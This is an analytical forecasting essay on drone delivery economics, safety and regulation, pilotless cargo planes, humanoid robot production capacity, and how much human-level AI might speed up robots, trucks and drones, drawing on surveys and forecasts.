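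The real cost of drone delivery is hard to find. Amazon charges Prime members $2.99 for drone delivery on small orders and nothing on orders above $50, but a company trying to attract customers may charge less than it spends. RFID世界网 repeats a claim that a Meituan delivery costs 2 to 3 yuan by drone and 6 to 8 by rider, but cites only unnamed online data. Meituan usually charges about the same for both, so if the claim were true, it should make a good margin on each drone order. But the drone business was still losing money in May. Its head, Mao Yinian, hoped its operations would be profitable within two to three years, not counting some of the company's other costs.

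### The safety record so far

In January 2026 Zipline reported 125 million miles of flight without a serious injury. In later slides it claimed no injuries at all in 2.3 million flights. By the rule used for truck crashes, the true rate is then 95% likely to be below about 1.3 injuries per million flights. A rate that low would be very good for the current business, but at a million flights a day it could mean more than one injury a day. Zipline also built much of its record with an older model that drops parcels by parachute, often over thinly populated countryside, while its newer model hovers above houses.

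Amazon has had more visible trouble. In October 2025 two of its drones hit the same crane in Arizona, and the next month one clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Flying's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* describes a February 2026 crash into an apartment building near Dallas. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that another drone hit a cable near Detroit in November and came down on a garage. Two federal agencies are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

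Cables are thin and cranes move, so both are hard to map. If Amazon made 500,000 deliveries over those 14 months, which is only a guess, it had about one such accident for every 125,000 deliveries. At 500 million deliveries a year, the same rate would produce 4,000 accidents a year, or 11 a day. Amazon will have to reduce that rate greatly before it can fly at that scale, even if nobody has been badly hurt so far.

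### Part 108 and who gives way

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires American drone pilots to keep their aircraft in sight. Companies that fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) need waivers or exemptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule called Part 108 that would make such flights routine for drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying at or below 400 feet.

The proposal would move responsibility for safety from individual pilots to the company operating the drones. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the company would train its own staff, and the requirements would be stricter where more people live under the flight path. A companion rule, Part 146, would require certification for firms that supply traffic data to drones.

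The main dispute is whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. Crewed aircraft have always had priority over drones in the United States. The FAA proposed requiring crewed aircraft that weren't broadcasting their position to yield to drones, except near airports, in busy airspace or over the most crowded areas. More than half of roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal concerned this question, according to DroneXL. Balloon pilots objected that they can't steer out of the way. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* adds that the cheap broadcasting device the FAA had in mind for them didn't exist yet.

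Some drone makers reply that detecting silent aircraft is very difficult and that more crewed aircraft should carry transmitters instead. The FAA's compromise requires drones to detect silent aircraft only in busy airspace or over dense populations. CSIS points out that population density is a poor guide to air traffic. Crop dusters, for instance, fly very low over fields where hardly anyone lives. The pilots have the stronger case, since a collision could kill them but not the drone's operator, though a strict detection rule would make each drone heavier and more expensive.

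President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish the Part 108 rule by February 1, 2026, but the agency missed that date and reopened the comment period instead. Harrison (2026) reports in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final text to the White House office that reviews regulations on July 10. The FAA also missed Congress's deadline of December 7, and Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review the next morning.

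Companies have kept expanding despite the delay, because the largest ones already have permission to fly. The rule would matter more to smaller companies and to anyone hoping to open hundreds of sites without negotiating exemptions. DroneXL warns that the rule could also hurt some small operators, because it would abolish the waivers they now rely on and favor highly automated drones.

### China and Europe

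China gave Meituan its first nationwide certificate for low-altitude deliveries in April 2025, but the company still has to arrange routes and landing points city by city. Industry analyst Zhang Yi told 陆涵之 that rules on collisions, emergency landings, noise and falling objects still needed to be clearer. *英媒赞叹中国无人机送货* (凤凰网财经, 2026) cites official figures showing that China's drones flew 45.3 million hours in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. Much of that was probably crop spraying, filming and inspection, so the total is a poor measure of drone freight.

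The European Union has had common drone rules since 2021. An operator that wants to fly drones out of sight generally assesses the risks of the flights and asks a national regulator for approval. The most trusted operators can get a certificate that lets them approve some of their own flights. Europe therefore had a legal route to out-of-sight delivery years before Part 108, but deliveries are still much rarer there than in the United States, so permissive rules alone are evidently not enough to make them common.

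Britain's regulator is more cautious. It limits Amazon to 100 deliveries a day from the company's only British drone site, in Darlington, according to *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026). That permission was due for renewal in December 2026, and accident investigators were examining an incident at the site.

### Uncrewed planes that carry a ton

A Cessna Caravan, a small propeller plane that couriers use to reach minor airports, can carry about 3,000 pounds, the weight of 600 of Amazon's heaviest drone parcels. The Californian company Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with nobody on board for about 12 minutes in late 2023 and has continued testing with support from the US Air Force. Two other American companies, Merlin and Joby's subsidiary Xwing, are also automating existing planes.

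In Europe, the Bulgarian-founded company Dronamics first flew its Black Swan, designed to carry 350 kilograms up to 2,500 kilometers, in 2023. Chinese companies have flown larger aircraft. Tengden tested a twin-engine cargo drone with a planned load of two tons in August 2024. Earlier that year, China's aviation regulator certified the design of AutoFlight's electric cargo aircraft, which takes off vertically and carries about 400 kilograms.

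Between 2011 and 2014, the US Marines used uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry supplies to bases in Afghanistan. But the military controlled the airspace and accepted risks that a civilian regulator would not.

Part 108 won't solve this for large planes, because a loaded Caravan weighs more than six times the proposed limit. Its maker would have to show that the automatic system can handle an engine failure or a lost radio link, and the operator would need its own approval. Existing rules also require a pilot to look out of the window for other aircraft. Scott O'Brien of Reliable Robotics told AIN that the FAA could in principle approve the company's planes under special conditions, but he wants it to accept electronic detection as a general substitute for eyesight.

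The savings are also modest. If a pilot costs $100 an hour and a full Caravan carries 600 parcels on a one-hour flight, removing the pilot saves about 17 cents a parcel, before the cost of any ground staff. An operator that struggles to find pilots for remote routes has a better reason to buy a drone.

### Which dates hold up?

Small drones already make routine deliveries in parts of Texas, Shenzhen and Rwanda. Companies have much bolder targets for 2030. Uber and Zipline want a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, so Zipline's volume would have to grow about fivefold every year. Amazon would have to grow about as fast to reach 500 million a year. Each company needs hundreds of launch sites, neighbors who will tolerate the noise, and far fewer accidents per flight. Money is a less immediate obstacle, since Zipline raised another $1.5 billion in November, according to The STAT Trade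 Times' *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network* (2026).

If American drones make 20,000 deliveries a day at the end of 2026 and double that every year, they will make 320,000 a day at the end of 2030, about 2% of today's instant deliveries, and pass a million a day in 2032. Walmart's volume has recently grown much faster than that and Meituan's more slowly, so a million a day in the early 2030s is a reasonable central guess. The investor Antonio Gracias, whose firm has money in Zipline, predicted in January 2026 that delivery by autonomous aircraft would become "standard" in five to ten years. By 2035 drones could be standard for delivering a forgotten ingredient or a bottle of medicine in an American suburb, but probably not for parcels in general, because most aren't urgent and can travel in a van with a hundred others.

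Large pilotless cargo planes are at roughly the stage driverless trucks had reached before their first regular service. At least one country, most likely China, will probably have a regular commercial route by 2030, perhaps to islands or mountain towns. A few such routes are plausible in the United States and Europe by 2035. Pilotless planes are very unlikely to carry a large share of air freight by then, because even a certified plane would have to build up a safety record before regulators let it fly regularly over cities.

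## Would human-level AI bring the robot and freight dates forward?

Suppose AI that can do nearly all office work arrives at the end of 2028, a date some forecasters would call late and others far too early. We can then ask how long caretaker robots and driverless trucks would take to follow. The AI could speed up the development of caretaker robots the most, because so much of their engineering is unfinished. Driverless trucks already run on some highways, so the AI could mainly help them spread.

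### What would still take time

A machine in daily use needs control software, a hardware design, a factory, evidence that it is safe, and permission to operate. Better AI could shorten some of this work much more than the rest.

Control software would probably gain the most. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the robot maker Figure AI reports that its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Much of the work of remote operators like 1X's is judgment, such as working out what "get the living room ready for guests" means, choosing an order for the jobs and checking the result. Human-level AI could do all that. But definitions of human-level AI like LEAP's leave out the skill of feeling that a sleeve has caught on someone's elbow. AI might find ways to learn this skill from fewer recordings, but somebody would still have to collect touch data from real contact.

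AI could also propose a hundred new designs for robot hands in a day. A workshop would then have to build the promising ones and run them until they broke. Engineers would have to run a finger for a year to find out whether it lasts that long, or use an accelerated test that may miss some failures.

Safety evidence accumulates faster when more machines are in use. Suppose a nursing home wants 95% confidence that a robot making four transfers a day drops someone less than once in 50 years. The makers would need about 219,000 transfers without a drop. Fifty robots would take three years to complete that many. A thousand would take 55 days, but they would also hurt more people if the design were dangerous. Simulated transfers could find many faults earlier, though only real ones can show whether the simulation is accurate. Trucks have the same problem accumulating the 200 million miles they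 need.

AI could draft a regulation in minutes and summarize every public comment on it, but ministers, judges and insurers would still have to make the decisions. They might become more cautious if AI had just put many people out of work.

### How fast could factories build robots?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion, and it mostly sets aside robots that build other robots.

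Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 factories made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months. They distrust that rate because the growth started from a few hundred machines and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. If output kept doubling at that rate, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

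To see what a sudden surge in demand can do, they looked at wars:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
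| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding the highest and lowest ratios. They then suppose that humanoid output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year, when demand surges. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5 to 5.5 times a year. After three years, output would be between about 9 million and 34 million a year, close to their rounded range of 10 to 30 million.

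Wartime factories had a buyer that was willing to buy everything they made and cared little about liability. But a robot that could do most manual jobs might attract more money than any weapon in the table.

Denain and Rivière get lower figures when they look at what factories need. With unlimited money, a Chinese company could probably build a robot factory in six to nine months. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

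Most parts are plentiful except precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement. The humanoid in their calculation uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 such humanoids even if every other buyer went without.

Allowing for both limits, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, if demand surges at the end of 2027. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simple hands. If the surge came a year later, it would delay these dates by up to a year.

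The need for dexterous hands could limit the supply of care robots. A robot with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers, which would cut today's ceiling from 500,000 robots to about 170,000. Drones face no comparable shortage. Denain and Rivière think factories could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030, though many would be too small to carry a useful parcel.

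### From 50,000 humanoids a year to a million

Research firms expect makers to ship between 50,000 and 60,000 humanoids in 2026. If the yearly rate was 50,000 in the middle of the year, reaching a million takes 4.3 doublings:

| Output doubles every | A million a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | August 2028 |
| 9 months | September 2029 |
| 12 months | October 2030 |
| 18 months | End of 2032 |

By Denain and Rivière's estimates, building a million robots a year would require about 11 million square feet of factory space, or roughly two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would also require twice as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now. They expect reducer suppliers to at least double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. If humanoid makers could buy half of the 2030 supply, they could build a million robots that year.

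So making a million humanoid robots a year by about 2030 looks physically possible without human-level AI, but nobody has yet shown that a million customers a year would want one. Entertainers and researchers won't buy that many. Human-level AI could make the biggest difference by making the robots useful enough to sell. If one in ten then went into care, the first year's output would include 100,000 caretakers, or about one for every twelve residents of American nursing homes. The number of robot caretakers would be limited much more by how well they can do the job than by how many can be made.

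### Weeks or decades?

Forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff think AI will remove most of these delays by designing the robots and running the factories. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated by about 2029. In the scenario itself, the United States uses superintelligent AI to industrialize rapidly and manufacture robots.

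Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories copy themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. They discuss the case for physical output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would set. They also argue that the case for runaway improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason might be that self-copying factories could keep doubling their output without new ideas.

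How soon robots could become widespread depends almost entirely on how quickly their number doubles. Going from 50,000 robots to 3 billion, nearly one for every worker in the world, takes about 16 doublings. That is four months if the number doubles weekly and 16 years if it doubles yearly. At the top of Denain and Rivière's wartime range, the number doubles about every five months, so the increase would take between six and seven years. Automating most of the economy by 2029 would require much faster doubling, unless "most of the economy" means office work.

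*My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates obstacles to better AI, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both seriously should expect a gradual takeoff over decades.

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, thinks people make bad predictions because they jump between processes that run at different speeds:

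- **Research.** A new idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- **Hype.** Advertisements for "AI agents" went from none to nearly every bus with an AI ad in San Francisco in about a year.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes twenty years or more, and hardware longer.
- **Reshaping the economy.** This takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale.

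Some of Brooks's examples show slow adoption better than others. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and Waymo's cars are still a tiny share of the traffic in San Francisco. Electricity also took about half a century to reach most American homes. But shipping containers spread faster than he suggests. The first container voyage was in 1956, and most countries had container ports by the early 1980s.

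Brooks also cites Linux, an operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. But Android phones, which run on Linux, went from launch to a billion users in about six years. The length of the delay depends heavily on the product and starting date chosen. Still, none of his examples reshaped the whole economy within ten years, which weighs against forecasts that robots will do so in two.

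In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks adds that one of his own research contributions, now used in drones and mobile robots, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

The wartime cases don't necessarily contradict Brooks, because his examples include the years it takes to persuade customers and reorganize businesses around a new machine. The wartime cases show how fast factories can produce something that a buyer is certain to take. American synthetic rubber grew from almost nothing into an industry in four years, but the government wanted all of it, and drivers didn't have to change anything to use tires made from it.

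One of Brooks's readers objected that the cycles seem to be getting shorter, and that AI might need perhaps ten years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had with every technology on his list. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't answer the strongest argument for faster change, which is that human-level AI, unlike electricity, could help design factories and train electricians.

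Brooks says that reshaping an economy takes essentially a human lifetime, and that this is no coincidence. AI could shorten the delay a lot if it comes from a shortage of engineers and managers, but won't shorten it much if it comes from people keeping their habits until they retire. The shortage looks like the bigger obstacle in trucking, where a few large companies can decide to change, while habit looks like the bigger one in care, where millions of families have to accept the robots.

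AI's own spread so far fits neither side's view very well. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, 15% of American workers used AI every day. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) gives median forecasts of 52% for 2030 and 67% for 2035. That would be faster than Brooks's twenty years, but slow for technology that needs only a phone or a computer.

### Scenarios that combine robots with software

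LEAP, the panel of AI experts, combined physical and cognitive progress in a single question. It described three levels of AI ability for the end of 2030:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI does about half of one-day freelance jobs | AI does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Also repair the plumbing, in any home in the world |
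| Cars | None can drive everywhere | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | They can also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

An ability counts if AI can do the work about as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost, even if nobody uses AI for it. None of the robots has to lift a person.

The panelists had to choose the scenario that would fit best overall, so their answers give little information about robots. In 2026 AI proved mathematical conjectures, which goes beyond the research ability in the slow scenario, while home robots had arguably not yet reached even the slow level. If that gap continued, a panelist in 2030 could reasonably choose "moderate" even if robots still needed help with the dishes. A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site, thought even the slow scenario was optimistic about robots. At the time, Metaculus users' median forecast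 for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, and Adam Jonas, a usually optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley, expected a humanoid for chores in about 2035.

The Forecasting Research Institute also misreported the answers to this question at first, presenting a share of the panel (23% for rapid progress) as a probability. The blogger titotal showed how much a share and a probability can differ. In a simplified version of that argument, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 23% of 90% plus 77% of 20%, or 36%.

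At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can tell exactly what the 23% means. The institute defended asking about the panel on the grounds that it can score those answers in 2030, and it said the error had little effect on its main findings. titotal accepted the point about scoring but wanted LEAP to ask directly about AI progress as well.

A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used similar scenarios but improved the question by asking for the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice. On average, the 69 economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters gave 45% to slow progress and 13% to rapid. These answers aren't independent of LEAP's, because respondents saw the earlier averages.

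Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the American economy in the rapid scenario, in which robots could work in any home or factory by the end of 2030. The median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while AI experts expected 5.3%. Without assuming the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 2.5%. Economists thought that in the rapid scenario the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

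An economy growing at 3.5% a year takes twenty years to double, so the economists are far closer to Brooks than to Davidson and MacAskill. Some of the economists may have found it hard to imagine the scenario fully. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Even if everyone agreed on a date for human-level AI, they would probably still disagree about when robots would be widely used.

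### What job forecasts suggest

Metaculus's forecasts of American employment give indirect evidence about both physical and office work. They don't cover truck drivers. The closest occupation is laborers and movers, who shift freight by hand. These were the median forecasts on December 5, 2026, as changes from 2025:

| Occupation | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half of the forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
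| Registered nurses | +3.5% | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1% to +29% |
| Construction workers | Not asked | +2.5% | −0.7% | −16% to +12% |
| Janitors and cleaners | Not asked | −2.1% | −2.8% | −17% to +7% |
| Laborers and movers | Not asked | −1.8% | −6.5% | −23% to +7% |
| Financial specialists | −0.4% | −3.3% | −9.7% | −27% to +4% |
| Software developers | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% | −32% to +5% |
| All employment | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11% to +5% |

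Forecasters expect office jobs to shrink more than manual ones, which is what we would expect if software arrives before robots. The forecast growth in nursing is weak evidence about caretaker robots, because it partly reflects an aging population and nurses do much besides lifting people. When asked separately to assume that AI stops improving on benchmarks, forecasters expect total employment to rise by 0.7% by 2035. Further AI progress therefore accounts for about three percentage points of the difference.

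In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Nathan Metzger says it is nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent, general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky replies, in effect, that humanoids are still experimental. Yann Rivière, who co-wrote the Epoch AI study, points out that replacing 7 million workers would take many robots.

The median forecast wouldn't require many robots, though. A 6.5% cut is about 455,000 jobs. If a robot working day and night did the work of two people, 230,000 robots would be enough, which is about three months' output at a million a year. Forecasters must therefore doubt that the robots will be good enough or that warehouses will adopt them quickly.

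Forecasts of job losses in office work have become smaller. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* forecast that the most exposed occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035. By December, the average forecast decline for the three hardest-hit occupations was just under 10%, even though several groups had by then brought forward their forecasts for advanced AI. Different people may have made the later forecasts, but the change fits the economists' view that very capable AI can coexist with slow changes in employment.

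### If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2028

The figures below are guesses about the first paid service in which a robot helps people out of bed without a caregiver doing the lifting. They show how much depends on the work that AI can't speed up.

| Work remaining after 2028 | Without human-level AI | With human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control software and hardware design | 6 years | 3 years |
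| First production line | 1 year | 1 year |
| Trials with frail people | 3 years | 2 years |
| Approval, insurance and public funding | 2 years | 1 year |
| Service begins | End of 2040 | End of 2035 |

On these guesses, human-level AI brings the first service forward by five years. Even if it finished the software and design overnight, the remaining work would last until the end of 2032. Companies could save some time by building the production line during the trials, but they might have to rebuild it. Anyone who thinks robot hands are nearly ready would shorten the first row in both columns and expect less benefit from AI.

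For trucks, the gain would come from faster expansion. A fleet of 200 at the end of 2026 that grew by 60% a year would drive a tenth of American tractor-trailer miles at the end of 2039. If human-level AI let the fleet double every year from 2029, it would reach that share in mid-2036, about three and a half years sooner. AI could plausibly help by learning to drive in snow, planning loads and attracting investors. Mechanics would still have to open depots in new cities, and one bad crash could halt the expansion.

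Delivery drones would probably gain a year or two at most, since better software could help them avoid cables but wouldn't make neighbors tolerate the noise. Crewless ocean ships would gain the least. AI could take over the navigator's job, but the ships would still need robots to repair engines at sea, and the mandatory international code isn't due until 2032.
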